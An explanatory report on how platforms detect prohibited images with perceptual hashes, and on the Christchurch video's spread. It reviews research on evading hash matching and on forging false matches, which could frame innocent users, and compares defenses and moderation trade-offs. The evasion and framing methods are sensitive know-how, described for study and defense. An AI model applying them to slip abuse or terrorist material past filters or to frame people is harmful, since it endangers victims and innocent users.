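A platform can exchange hashes with other companies without sharing the pictures themselves, which is especially important for child abuse images because they should be copied no more than necessary. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) explains that software can determine from the hashes alone whether two files are the same or similar. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the US runs several exchanges where hotlines and platforms share hashes of suspected abuse material. For terrorist content, member companies share hashes through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body. Meta (2022) said it expected HMA to be most useful to smaller companies with fewer resources.

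Storage isn't a serious obstacle. A PDQ hash takes up 32 bytes, so 10 million need about 320 megabytes. Meta wants HMA to handle that many on a single machine with less than 8 gigabytes of memory, and 100 million on several machines. Speed is more of a problem in an emergency. Meta aims for HMA to start matching a newly added hash within ten minutes, but allows up to a day for it to fetch hashes from outside sources.

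Sharing hashes also spreads mistakes. A company that receives a hash can't reconstruct the picture from it, so it has to trust whoever added it, as Twenning and colleagues point out. If someone adds a news photo of a bombing by mistake, every platform that uses the list may remove copies of it. Many companies therefore have people check matches, at least for child abuse material. Reviewers can correct false matches but not missed copies, which the software never sends them. HMA also has a switch for disabling a single hash, with a goal of stopping further matches within ten minutes.

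### The Christchurch video

On March 15, 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the shootings live on Facebook. Fewer than 200 people watched the broadcast, and the original video had about 4,000 views before Facebook removed it, according to the company's statement *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019). By then, someone on the message board 8chan had already linked to a copy on a file-sharing site.

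Facebook hashed the original video so that its software could remove similar ones automatically. In the first 24 hours, the company removed about 1.5 million copies. It blocked more than 1.2 million of them at upload and removed the other 300,000 or so after they had appeared.

That is a success rate of about 80% at upload, but only among the copies that Facebook found. The company didn't estimate how many it missed, and any missed copies would lower the rate. The figures also come from Facebook alone. Still, matching did work that people could not have done by hand, since 1.5 million removals in a day is more than 17 per second.

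The software missed many copies because they no longer looked enough like the original. Facebook found and blocked more than 800 visually distinct versions, according to its second statement, *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019). That averages nearly 1,900 removed copies per version, although a few versions probably accounted for most of the copies. Once Facebook had the hash of a version, its software could block further copies of it, but a person or another system had to find each new version first.

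Rosen says these versions came from two sources. A group worked together to upload copies edited to defeat detection, and a much wider range of people made matching harder without intending to. Some filmed a television or computer with their phones, or recorded their screens. One screen recording, which matched the copy on 8chan, showed a browser's bookmarks toolbar. Websites and pages also re-cut and re-recorded the video to attract people looking for it. Rosen doesn't say how many versions came from each source, so the figures don't show which caused more of the missed copies.

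Some people who shared the video supported the killer, while others were curious or wanted to condemn him. A hash can't show why someone posted a video. Facebook avoided this problem by prohibiting the video altogether, even in posts that raised awareness and in excerpts from news reports. Every correct match was then a violation, but the ban also removed posts that Facebook might otherwise have allowed.

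Facebook's best addition during the crisis was experimental software that compared soundtracks, which could recognize a video filmed from a screen even when the picture had changed too much to match. Facebook also shared the roughly 800 versions through GIFCT's database, along with web addresses where people had posted the video. Addresses help because a post that contains only a link to another site has no video for the software to compare.

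GIFCT's *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* (2023) reports that the organization's shared hash database had grown to cover attackers' manifestos. GIFCT had also adopted vPDQ and was extending hashing to PDF files and text. Audio matching was still a gap in 2023, four years after Facebook had needed it to find copies of the Christchurch video.

### Pictures that no database contains

Hash matching misses a new picture from an AI image generator, just as it misses a newly taken photo, because no hash of it has been stored. Once a reviewer has found the picture and stored its hash, the software can block copies of it, but it won't recognize the next picture from the same generator. Even if someone asks the generator for the same scene again, the new picture will usually have a different arrangement of light and dark.

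Platforms need classifiers to detect new material. Google, for example, offers certain partners both a tool that finds previously hashed abuse videos and a classifier, according to Global Child Exploitation Policy. But classifiers can miss new material too, as they did with the Christchurch broadcast. Nobody had a copy to hash while the gunman was filming, so only a classifier or a person could have caught the video.

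Facebook's classifiers didn't flag the video. Rosen explains that they need many thousands of examples, which the company had for nudity, terrorist propaganda and graphic violence. Live broadcasts of shootings are rare, so Facebook had few to train them on. Such videos can also look like footage from video games. Classifiers sensitive enough to flag anything similar might have sent reviewers thousands of game streams, and the reviewers could have missed a real attack among them.

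No viewers reported the video during the 17 minutes it was live, and the first report arrived 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Facebook gave faster review to reports about recently ended broadcasts only if they concerned suicide. This report was for another reason, so Facebook handled it under a different procedure.

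## How well hash matching withstands deliberate changes to an image

The people who edited copies of the Christchurch video to defeat Facebook's software probably learned only whether a copy stayed up. Researchers who test hashes usually have much more information, because they run the hashing software themselves and can read the hash of every trial picture. They measure how often they can alter a known picture so that it no longer matches but people still recognize it.

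Published success rates for evading hash matching range from 1% to over 99%, sometimes for the same hashing algorithm. Much of the difference comes from how much the researchers required the hash to change, how much they let the image change, and how many trial images they let the attacker hash.

The amount of change to a picture is called its distortion. A common measure is the square root of the average squared change in the picture's brightness values, with each value scaled from 0 to 1. If every value changes by 0.1, the distortion is 0.1. It is also 0.1 if a quarter of the values change by 0.2 and the rest stay the same.

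### Five hashes that nearly always failed

Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2022), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, tested PDQ, two versions of an older hash called pHash, and two simpler hashes. They were studying client-side scanning, in which software on a phone hashes pictures before an encrypted messaging app sends them. Since the software would run on the user's device, they assumed that an attacker could hash any number of trial pictures and knew the threshold, but not how the hash worked. They set no limit on distortion, but kept it as low as they could and reported it afterward.

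In ten rounds of 1,000 pictures, Jain and colleagues altered every picture enough to escape a match for four of the five hashes. For the fifth, they failed on one picture in one round. Even with PDQ's threshold at 90 bits, almost three times the 31 that Meta recommends, a distortion of 0.1 or less was enough to escape a match for 73% of the pictures. They call changes of that size imperceptible, although PDQ seemed to need more visible changes than the other hashes.

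They think that perceptual hashes may be inherently vulnerable, because a hash that changes gradually with the picture lets an attacker feel the way out of a match. For the version of pHash that keeps its wave-pattern numbers instead of turning them into bits, they also proved how much change an attacker needs at minimum. If *δ* is the list of changes to the shrunken picture's pixels and *A* is the wave transform, the hash moves by ‖*Aδ*‖, where ‖ ‖ is the length of a list of numbers (the square root of the sum of their squares). The transform never lengthens a list, so

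‖*Aδ*‖ ≤ ‖*δ*‖

An attacker therefore has to make changes with a total length of at least *T* to move the hash by a distance *T*. With the widest threshold tested, 1.6, and a picture of 32 × 32 pixels, that is a distortion of 1.6 / 32 = 0.05, so the proof rules out evasion only by very small changes. In a test on this step alone, the researchers needed changes no more than twice the minimum length for 96% of pictures.

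A platform could respond by widening its threshold. Jain and colleagues estimated how many harmless pictures PDQ would then flag, assuming a database of 100,000 prohibited pictures and the 4.5 billion pictures shared daily on WhatsApp in 2017. The percentages are calculated from their estimates.

| PDQ threshold | Normalized distance | Harmless pictures flagged per day | Share of all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
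| 30 bits | 0.12 | 5 million | 0.1% |
| 70 bits | 0.27 | 7 million | 0.2% |
| 85 bits | 0.33 | 135 million | 3% |
| 90 bits | 0.35 | 1.6 billion | 36% |

The figure for 30 bits is far higher than would be expected if the bits of a PDQ hash behaved like coin tosses, and it may be too high. Three of the other hashes also flagged about 5 million pictures at their tightest thresholds, which would be a strange coincidence if the matched pictures were unrelated. More likely, ImageNet, the photo collection that the researchers used, contains near-copies, although the researchers assumed that it didn't. The steep rise after 70 bits is more informative because near-copies can't explain it.

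Jain and colleagues also considered adding the hashes of altered pictures to the database. They made 50 altered versions of each of 100 pictures and found that the distance between the hashes of two versions was about the same as the matching threshold, so storing one version would not reliably catch another. Apple had planned to act only after an account had several matches. In a simple model, each offender sent 1,000 pictures, including 100 prohibited ones that had all been altered. Offenders and innocent users were about equally likely to reach any given number of matches. Matching would still catch people who share prohibited pictures without altering them.

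Hashes learned by a neural network were no safer. In a 2022 post published by Imperial College London, members of the same group tested a hash built on the winning model from Facebook's Image Similarity Challenge. They altered all 100 pictures enough to avoid a match, and at the tightest threshold 73% needed a distortion below 0.1. That threshold flagged 1% of harmless pictures, or about 45 million a day on WhatsApp. A company that couldn't review so many would have to tighten the threshold further, which makes evasion easier.

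### The case that hashes are robust

Madden and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2024. They argued that earlier studies had ignored the limits real attackers face and criticized the hashes unfairly. Like Jain's group, they assumed black-box access, but they allowed only about 5,000 trials per picture and a distortion below 0.1. They counted an attack as successful only if it moved the hash by a normalized distance of 0.3, since most unrelated pictures are at least that far apart.

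Several kinds of attack were tested on 100 pictures. The table shows the success rate of the best attack against each hash, including at distances other than 0.3.

| Normalized distance the hash had to move | PDQ | NeuralHash | PhotoDNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 64% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 77% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 1% | 28% | 92% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 1% |

These results support the claim that PDQ is robust at 0.3, but they give little support for the same claim about PhotoDNA. Madden and colleagues describe all three hashes as notably robust in their summary, but in their appendix they limit the claim about this kind of attack to "some" hashes, such as PDQ and NeuralHash.

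The distance of 0.3 is also larger than an evader needs. A picture escapes once its hash is just past the platform's threshold, which for PDQ is about 0.12 if the platform follows Meta's recommendation. At that threshold, the best attack on PDQ would have succeeded between 10% and 64% of the time. The 0.3 figure applies only to a platform that tolerates differences of about 77 bits. A platform might be able to do that, since Jain's estimates of false matches rise little between 30 and 70 bits. But those estimates assume a database of 100,000 pictures, and false matches increase with database size. Jain and colleagues cite a figure of 47.2 million for NCMEC's database.

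Differences in distance and distortion can't explain why the two groups disagree about PDQ, because Jain's group moved the hash even further, past 0.35, and still kept 73% of the pictures within a distortion of 0.1. The most obvious remaining difference is the number of trials. Madden and colleagues put the maximum in Jain's study at 8 million per picture. Most pictures needed only a few percent of that, which is still dozens of times more than the other group's 5,000.

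How many pictures an attacker can realistically try depends on where the hashing software runs. PDQ's code is public, so anyone can hash as many pictures as they like on their own computer. Madden and colleagues set a limit of 5,000 partly because they had to use slow software. If only the platform can run the hash, an attacker has to upload every trial picture, and the platform would probably close the account long before the 5,000th. Madden and colleagues' assumptions therefore restrict the attacker too much for client-side scanning with a public hash, and too little for an ordinary website with a secret one.

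The distortion limit is harder to judge, because fine grain and soft shading can produce the same number. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also measured structural similarity, a score of how alike two pictures look, where 1 means identical. Its altered pictures scored about 0.62 at a distortion of 0.045 and 0.33 at 0.1. These scores cast doubt on the claim that a distortion of 0.1 is generally imperceptible, though Jain's alterations were smoother.

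Evaders may not care whether their changes are visible. People watched copies of the Christchurch video that someone had filmed from a television. Madden and colleagues applied ordinary edits to 1,000 pictures without limiting the distortion. Compression and resizing never moved a hash by 0.3, but rotation, which an attacker can do without seeing the hash, did so for at least 96% of pictures with each of the three hashes.

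### Randomizing the hash

Madden and colleagues also propose defending against such attacks by flipping a random share of the bits in each hash. An attacker trying to move a picture's hash far from the original relies on how the distance changes after each small alteration, and the random flips obscure those changes. With 10% of the bits flipped, the share of pictures on which the best attack succeeded at a distance of 0.3 fell from 92% to 27% for PhotoDNA and from 28% to 2% for NeuralHash.

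The improvement depends on the threshold. At a distance of 0.1, the defense cut the attack's success rate from 64% to zero for PDQ and from 99% to 21% for NeuralHash, but the attack still succeeded every time against PhotoDNA. Flipping 20% or 30% of the bits gave almost the same results as flipping 10%.

The researchers didn't measure how many genuine copies the platform would miss. Their defense flips about 26 of PDQ's 256 bits. If shrinking a picture changes its hash by 10 bits, as in Cole's example, the hash after the flips would differ from the stored one by about 34 bits on average, because a few flips undo existing differences. The platform would then usually miss the copy at a threshold of 31 bits. It could widen the threshold, but would lose some of the protection against false matches.

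Random flips only slow an attacker down, because someone with enough tries can average out the noise. Madden and colleagues assume a limit on tries in their mathematical argument for robustness, so the defense would help least in the case that worried Jain's group, where the software is on the attacker's own phone.

### False matches on purpose

An attacker can also alter a harmless picture until it matches a prohibited one. In *Squint Hard Enough*, Prokos, Fendley and colleagues (2023) assumed that the attacker could run the hashing software and knew one hash in the database, but had never seen the picture that produced it. They used a leaked copy of PhotoDNA and the public version of PDQ.

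The attack on PDQ produced a false match for all 30 pairs of pictures tested. The PhotoDNA results are less clear, because the success rate is 17 of 30 pairs in the paper's text but 83–90% in its comparison of different versions of the attack.

The PDQ result depends on a wide threshold. Prokos and colleagues chose 90 bits because no two of 157 unrelated pictures had hashes closer than 92 bits. Jain estimates that with a database of 100,000, PDQ would flag more than a third of all pictures at that threshold. A platform would therefore need a much tighter one, so an attacker would have to get closer to the stored hash. Prokos's team could do that with PDQ, even reaching an identical hash, but the picture became very noisy. With PhotoDNA, they got much closer matches while damaging the picture only slightly.

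Madden and colleagues produced no false matches at a distance of 0.1 on any of the three hashes. As with evasion, they allowed far fewer trials, and they note that Prokos's pictures exceeded their distortion limit. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (2026) reported different pictures with exactly the same NeuralHash, and others whose PhotoDNA hashes nearly matched after roughly 25,000 to 131,000 calculations. That is more than Madden's limit on trials, but an ordinary computer can easily do it.

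Deliberate false matches can harm people who have never shared anything prohibited. Prokos and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. Someone who receives notice of matches, such as a dishonest employee, could spread an innocent-looking picture that matches a stored hash and learn who forwards it. Someone able to add pictures to the database could submit a prohibited picture altered so that its hash is close to that of a political poster, and everyone who shared the poster would be flagged. The same method could frame one person if the attacker knew a picture that person was going to send.

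On an ordinary website, human review limits the damage from a false match. A reviewer can recognize a political poster and dismiss the match, and the company could already see the picture. In encrypted messaging, the match may itself give the company access to a private picture, so the harm occurs before anyone reviews it. Review also doesn't always protect users afterward. According to Prokos and colleagues, US companies often ban users whom they have reported for child abuse material, even when the police decide that the match was false. Employees with access to private data may also misuse it. In 2019, US prosecutors charged several Twitter employees with spying on critics of the Saudi government.

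### Hashes that come with a proof

A hash that resists known attacks may still fail against a better one. In 2025, Singhi, Gupta and Struppek presented *DINOHash*, a learned hash trained on altered images to make it resistant. Sun and colleagues still evaded it in every white-box test, where the attacker has full knowledge of the hash.

A certified radius gives stronger assurance. If a change to an image is smaller than the radius, it provably cannot undo a match, whatever method the attacker uses. An image may still match after a larger change, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

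In *CertPHash*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) obtain certified radii by training a new neural network to resist both evasion and deliberate false matches. Their training method lets separate verification software prove limits on how much the network's output can change. They report strong performance at detecting illicit content.

Sun and colleagues tested two of these hashes, C-PDNA and C-PDQ, with the same threshold they used for every hash, 20% of the bits. C-PDNA matched about 6% of pairs of unrelated pictures. C-PDQ matched all of them, which makes it useless as a filter at that setting, though the threshold may not suit hashes that Yang's group designed. A proof that a hash resists evasion doesn't show that it can distinguish one picture from another, because a hash that matched every picture would never miss a copy.

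A platform that adopted CertPHash would have to replace its existing hash function and recalculate the hashes in its database from the original pictures. Companies that received only hashes from a shared database couldn't do this themselves.

### DualShield's noisy vote

Sun and colleagues propose DualShield to protect an existing learned hash without retraining it. DualShield changes how the platform compares pictures and alters each picture before publication.

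Hash matching can use randomized smoothing, a method researchers first developed for image classifiers. The software adds random noise to both the stored picture and the upload, hashes the noisy versions and checks whether they match. It repeats this thousands of times with new noise and uses the majority result. An attacker can easily find a small change that defeats a single comparison, but finding one that defeats most of the noisy comparisons is much harder.

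The vote also provides a certified radius. If *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise and *p* is the share of noisy comparisons that match, then

*R* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, which turns a probability into a value. If *σ* is 0.25 and *p* is 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and the radius *R* is about 0.32. With the same *σ*, *R* is 0 if only half the comparisons match, because Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, and about 0.58 if 99% match.

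The formula works because a change to the upload shifts the whole cloud of noisy versions. For a change of size *d*, the share of matches can't fall below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d* / *σ*)

In the example, a change of 0.2 leaves at least Φ(1.28 − 0.8), or about 68%, of the votes for a match, which is still a majority. At a change of 0.32, the guaranteed share falls to one half, so the proof doesn't guarantee a match for changes of that size or larger.

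The software can't calculate *p* exactly, so it runs 5,000 noisy comparisons and uses a cautious lower estimate, with 99.9% confidence for each pair of pictures. If all 5,000 comparisons match, the lower estimate of *p* is about 0.9986. With the experiments' *σ* of 0.10, *R* is then 0.10 × 2.993, or 0.2993. Seven of the eight hashes had exactly this average radius. The reported figure of about 0.3 for every hash is therefore the most the test could certify, and it doesn't show that the hashes are equally robust.

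The certified radius is also very small. It measures the total length of the change across the whole picture, not an average. Each test picture had 512 × 512 pixels with three color values per pixel, or 786,432 values. Changing about 5,850 of these values, less than 1%, by the smallest step an ordinary image file allows (1/255) produces a change with a total length of 0.3. The weakest attacks in the study had a total length of 40, more than 130 times the certified radius. The evidence that DualShield resists realistic attacks therefore comes from the experiments, not the proof.

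### Hardening a picture before publication

Even with the noisy vote, some pictures have hashes close to the threshold for a match. DualShield therefore also alters each picture slightly before publication, so that later copies match more reliably and unrelated pictures remain distinct. Sun and colleagues call this hardening. The platform publishes and stores only the hardened version, so an attacker who downloads the picture has to start from that version.

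The researchers tested both parts on eight learned hashes, with 300 pictures for each. The table gives the average success rate of white-box attackers who also knew how the defense worked. The rate for each distortion is the average of the results for the individual hashes.

| Distortion | No defense | Noisy vote only | Noisy vote and hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.045 | 95.9% | 25.5% | 0.1% |
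| 0.10 | 99.9% | 45.1% | 4.6% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 60.8% | 30.8% |
| Average | 98.6% | 43.8% | 11.8% |

The two parts together cut the average attack success rate from 98.6% to 11.8%, but results varied widely between hashes. At the highest distortion, attackers still defeated SimDINO 98% of the time and NeuralHash 60%. The average also includes C-PDQ, which counted as a perfect defense because it matched every pair of pictures. Without it, the average is 13.5%.

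Black-box attackers, who could see only a score for each trial, succeeded 20.6% of the time without DualShield and 1.3% with it. Nearly all of the improvement came from hardening, since the noisy vote alone lowered their success only to 18.0%. The attackers were limited to 1,500 trials per picture, fewer than even Madden and colleagues allowed, so these figures don't show how DualShield would perform against an attacker like the one in Jain's study.

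A platform can't harden a picture that is already in circulation. For the millions of known abuse pictures in existing databases, it can use only the noisy vote, so the more relevant success rates are 43.8% for white-box attackers and 18.0% for black-box ones. Hardening suits a news agency or photographer who publishes a picture and wants to find copies later. But the first publisher of a new abuse picture is the person the platform wants to stop. To harden such a picture in time, the platform would have to alter every upload before anyone else could download it, and the uploader would still have the original.

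Altering every upload would also be noticeable. For most of the hashes, the hardened pictures had an average structural similarity of only about 0.6 to 0.75 to the originals, and some showed visible differences in texture, although Sun and colleagues describe the changes as imperceptible. The platform could harden pictures less strongly, but this would weaken the protection.

The certified radius covers only changes to a picture's brightness and color values, not cropping or rotation, and DualShield made some hashes worse at recognizing pictures after those edits. For SSCD, a hash designed to detect copies, even the mildest crop tested prevented a match for 79% of pictures, compared with 2% without the defense. The mildest rotation prevented a match for 69%, up from about 1%. A platform that used DualShield with SSCD would resist skilled attackers much better, but it would miss many more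 cropped screenshots.

The noisy vote is also hard to fit into the way platforms share and search hashes. The software adds noise to the stored picture, which a company that received only a hash from NCMEC or GIFCT doesn't have. Whoever holds the picture could share the hashes of many noisy versions, but that would greatly enlarge the database. Making thousands of comparisons for each candidate match would also be slow, and Sun and colleagues list the amount of computing required among the remaining problems. A platform could reserve the vote for uploads that nearly match a stored picture, but it would then miss any copy whose hash an attacker had already moved far from the stored picture's hash. The eight hashes in the tests didn't include PDQ or PhotoDNA, so nobody yet knows how much the method would help the hashes that most platforms run.

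## How platforms respond, and what each response costs

Better image hashes don't help with coded words, links or fake accounts, so platforms also update word lists and models faster, adjust detection thresholds, examine how accounts behave, send posts to human reviewers, issue warnings instead of bans, and replace older classifiers with large language models. These responses take up reviewers' time, cause posts to be wrongly removed or reduce users' privacy, and most of them give users a reason to adapt again.

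### A game in which the platform moves first

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Classification*, modeled this kind of adaptation as a game with two players. The rule-setter moves first and chooses a classifier. The other player knows the classifier and can alter the input before submitting it, at some cost. On a platform, a user who starts with the post *x* chooses the version *x′* with the highest value of

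(gain from getting *x′* past the classifier) − (cost of changing *x* into *x′*)

Altering a post may take effort or leave readers unable to understand it, so a user does it only if the gain outweighs these drawbacks. The platform wants to make the right decision about the original post but receives only the altered one.

In an example with invented numbers, a classifier scores posts from 0 to 1, and the platform removes those that score 0.8 or more. An author gains three points if a post stays up and loses one point for each 0.05 they take off its score. Authors will therefore lower a score by up to 0.15 to keep a post up, so posts that originally scored between 0.8 and 0.95 all stay up.

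A platform that expects evasion can set the threshold at 0.65. Users whose posts scored 0.8 or more would then need more than three points to get under it, so they give up. The platform removes the same posts it would have removed at 0.8 if nobody had evaded. But users whose posts scored between 0.65 and 0.8, which the platform meant to leave up, now have to alter them to keep them up. For example, a nurse whose caption scores 0.7 has to disguise it or the platform will remove it.

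Hardt and colleagues found fast methods for choosing a nearly optimal classifier when the effort needed to evade it has a certain simple structure. They proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases quickly. Platforms also don't know how much effort evasion takes. A drug dealer may gain far more from a post than a nurse does and go to more trouble over it. Users don't know the classifier either, and the makers of Chinese film recaps probably altered many words that no filter targeted.

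The model still helps predict which responses will last. A platform can make evasion less worthwhile by judging posts on features that are hard to change, or by reducing what users gain from evading.

### Faster updates

Users can get around an updated word list with a new spelling, which takes almost no effort, but to get around an updated list of blocked websites they have to set up a new site. Meta's *Measures We've Put in Place to Fight Child Exploitation* (2026) describes ads that looked harmless but led people to illegal material elsewhere. Meta now examines where an ad leads as well as what it shows. When it blocks a link, it also searches for existing ads, posts and comments that contain the link and deletes them.

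Meta has also built an AI agent that probes Meta's defenses for weaknesses, to find new tactics before they spread. The company hasn't published how many weaknesses the agent has found. TikTok relies partly on people for early warning. In South Korea, local experts advise it on emerging risks and nuanced expressions, according to The Korea Times' *Inside TikTok's transparency center* (2026).

Testing a new AI model before deploying it slows a platform's response to evasion, while users can respell a word in seconds. Meta says it tests every AI model in several phases and lets it take over enforcement only after it has consistently done better than the existing systems.

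### Stricter thresholds

A platform that misses more posts because of altered wording can also lower the classifier score at which it acts. The platform only has to change one setting and needs no new training data, but the change can produce many false positives.

In an illustrative example, 1,000 of 1,000,000 posts break a rule. Before users adapt, the classifier catches 900 of these violations and wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 permitted posts. Once users start evading it, the classifier catches only 500 at the same threshold. To catch 900 again, the platform has to use a threshold that wrongly flags 3% of permitted posts.

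| Situation | Violations caught | Permitted posts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before evasion | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| After evasion, same threshold | 500 | 9,990 | 5% |
| After evasion, stricter threshold | 900 | 29,970 | 3% |

The stricter threshold catches 400 more violations but also flags 19,980 more permitted posts, about 50 for each extra violation. Whether that is acceptable depends on the rule and on what happens to a flagged post. Reviewing 50 extra posts may be worthwhile to find one threat of violence, but few people would accept the automatic deletion of 50 permitted posts to catch one more rude comment.

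### Meta's move in the other direction

In January 2025, Meta limited automated scanning to serious offenses and said it would wait for somebody to report a post before acting on milder violations. Mark Zuckerberg also announced that the company's filters would need "much higher confidence before taking down content", according to Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*.

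According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed millions of posts a day in December 2024 and estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes, not counting its actions against large spam attacks. It then turned off automated systems that made too many errors, raised thresholds, and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. By the end of March, mistakes in the US had halved. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%.

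Social Media Today and SMEX, a digital rights group based in Lebanon, both objected that the numbers looked better partly because Meta was looking for fewer violations. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported that Facebook acted on 3.4 million posts for hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, the fewest since 2018. Spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million in one quarter.

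Precision, the share of removals that were correct, is a better test because it doesn't automatically improve when a company removes less. The December 2024 estimate implies a precision of 80–90%. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, and Instagram's figure had risen to around 92% by mid-2026. Precision has therefore probably improved, but by much less than a 75% drop in mistakes suggests. The comparison is rough because the early estimate left out large spam attacks and the later figures may include them.

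The drawback was that a larger share of views went to violating posts. On Facebook, the estimated share for bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter of 2025, which Meta attributed to a burst of such posts in March. The share for violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, which Meta attributed partly to its effort to reduce mistakes.

Waiting for reports works especially badly against coded posts, because the people who understand a code are often its intended audience, and outsiders don't know there is anything to report. However, a higher threshold removes some of the reason for using code. In the earlier example, a caption about contraception scored 0.73 with the word "sex". At a threshold of 0.95 the caption would stay up, so the educator would have no reason to write "seggs" if she knew about the change.

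### Signals from accounts and behavior

Respelling a caption doesn't change how old an account is, whom it contacts or where its links lead, so Meta looks for suspicious combinations of metadata and behavior. It also has a policy on coordinated inauthentic behavior, in which networks of accounts mislead people with false identities. Meta (2026) says in a threat report that it bases enforcement of this policy on deception and coordination, whatever the accounts post, so better code words wouldn't help such a network avoid enforcement.

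These signals can also help tell a dealer from a nurse who uses the same altered spelling, since the two probably differ in whom they message and what they link to.

There is some evidence that checking more than names helps catch impersonators. Meta used to look for matching names. Its newer AI system also considers profile details and posting patterns, and Meta says user reports of accounts impersonating public figures fell by 80%. However, people report only the impostors they recognize, so more convincing fakes would also reduce reports.

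Detecting evasion through behavior requires the platform to analyze everyone's activity, including that of people who have never broken a rule. Mistakes also do more harm, because the user may lose an account rather than a post. Innocent people can be drawn into a network's activity, and in late 2025 Meta changed its rules to help genuine communities stay up when a deceptive operation had targeted or taken them over. Meta has also strengthened its detection of people who open new accounts after a ban. Someone banned by mistake who opens a new account would look much like a returning offender.

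### More human review

Human reviewers, unlike a stricter classifier, can tell the 900 violations in the example from the 29,970 permitted posts flagged with them. Reviewing all of these posts at 30 seconds each would take about 257 hours, compared with 91 hours before evasion. The work can also harm reviewers psychologically, and they disagree about difficult posts.

TikTok told The Korea Times that it removes videos automatically only when its systems are highly confident, and sends ambiguous cases, such as bullying and misinformation, to human reviewers. Its systems may have trouble telling kombucha from alcohol, or a religious symbol from an extremist logo. In South Korea, where staff who know the language and culture review posts, automation accounted for about 87% of removals in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 96.7% worldwide. The lower share could mean that South Korean posts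 receive more human attention, or that the software works less well in Korean.

Both companies are nevertheless cutting human review. Capital's *TikTok a anunțat concedieri masive în echipele de moderare*, a Romanian report based on The Independent, says that TikTok planned to cut about 300 jobs in Ireland, after more than 400 trust and safety staff had left its London offices the year before. Moderators said that the AI missed emoji combinations that commenters used to avoid detection, mistook hand gestures for guns and could mistake marks on walls for blood. The moderators had jobs at stake, but their complaint about emoji matches research on coded language.

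AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June 2026, according to an Axios report cited in Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. Meta has not published an experiment that compares evasion with more and with fewer reviewers.

### Warnings in place of bans

Putting a warning on a search term instead of blocking it gives people less reason to disguise the term, because the plain spelling still returns results. However, people who ignore the warning can still find the material. In 2012 Instagram blocked some eating-disorder tags and put warnings on others. Researchers later found 672 altered spellings, but these came from both kinds of tag, so the total doesn't show whether warnings led to fewer than blocking did.

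Meta lets users clear a first, less serious violation from their record by completing a short education program. Over three months in 2025, according to Meta's second-quarter report, 80% of Facebook users and 85% of Instagram users who started the program finished it, and Meta cleared over two million violations. Nearly half of those who answered a question about the rule they broke said they hadn't known it. People who don't know a rule can't be trying to evade it, so explaining it makes more sense for them than a stricter filter. Meta didn't report whether people who finished the program broke fewer rules afterward.

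Platforms can also add context to posts instead of removing them. In early 2025 Meta began testing Community Notes, which let users write and rate notes on misleading posts. These notes reach coded misinformation only if someone who understands the code chooses to explain it.

### Replacing classifiers with language models

Language models recognize many altered expressions that trained classifiers miss, as the tests on TikTok captions and Bluesky posts showed, and platforms hope to use this ability at scale. Meta says its newer systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages. One of these systems stopped 5,000 attempts a day to trick people into giving up their login details, none of which a review team had caught before. TikTok was piloting language models in 2025, according to its *Q3 2025 Quarterly Safety Report*. Ali Law, TikTok's policy director for Northern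 Europe, told Jacobs, a reporter for the British broadcaster LBC, that newer models can tell a knife in a cooking video from a knife in a violent one.

Critics doubt that the models are as good with coded language. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, has had confidential early access to the new system. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board welcomes the possibility of fewer wrongful removals but lists coded language, sarcasm and humor among the things language models struggle with. It also warns that the models may be biased and may hallucinate, inventing facts about a post.

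Meta employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that the change had been "a mess", according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). They said the systems often miss nuance, particularly outside English, and that users have more trouble getting mistakes corrected. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations.

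Both accounts could be accurate. An average across all posts can improve while results get worse for slang in a small language, because such slang appears in few posts. Meta's figures also don't separate coded posts from ordinary ones.

Meta decides whether a model is ready by comparing its decisions with those of the company's most experienced reviewers. If the reviewers don't recognize a code, they will label the post harmless, and a model that correctly flagged it would score worse.

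### Secrecy and the duty to explain

Platforms have a reason not to disclose what triggered a removal, since secrecy makes evasion harder. A user who learns which word triggered it can change only that word. Without an explanation, the user has to guess, and each wrong guess risks another penalty.

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users a statement of reasons when they remove a post, reduce its visibility or suspend an account. The statement must include the facts the platform relied on, any use of automation, which rule the post broke and why, and how to contest the decision. It must be as precise as reasonably possible and let the user appeal effectively. The law exempts deceptive commercial content posted in bulk, where an explanation would mostly help spammers.

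In practice an explanation can be very general. The European Commission keeps a public database of these statements, and its *Statement of reason details* (2026) reproduces one that TikTok submitted in May. TikTok wrote that it had acted on a report alleging a violation of its guidelines, cited its rule on harassment and bullying, and restated its general policy. None of this identifies a particular word or scene. The user may have received more detail, since platforms have to leave personal data out of the database.

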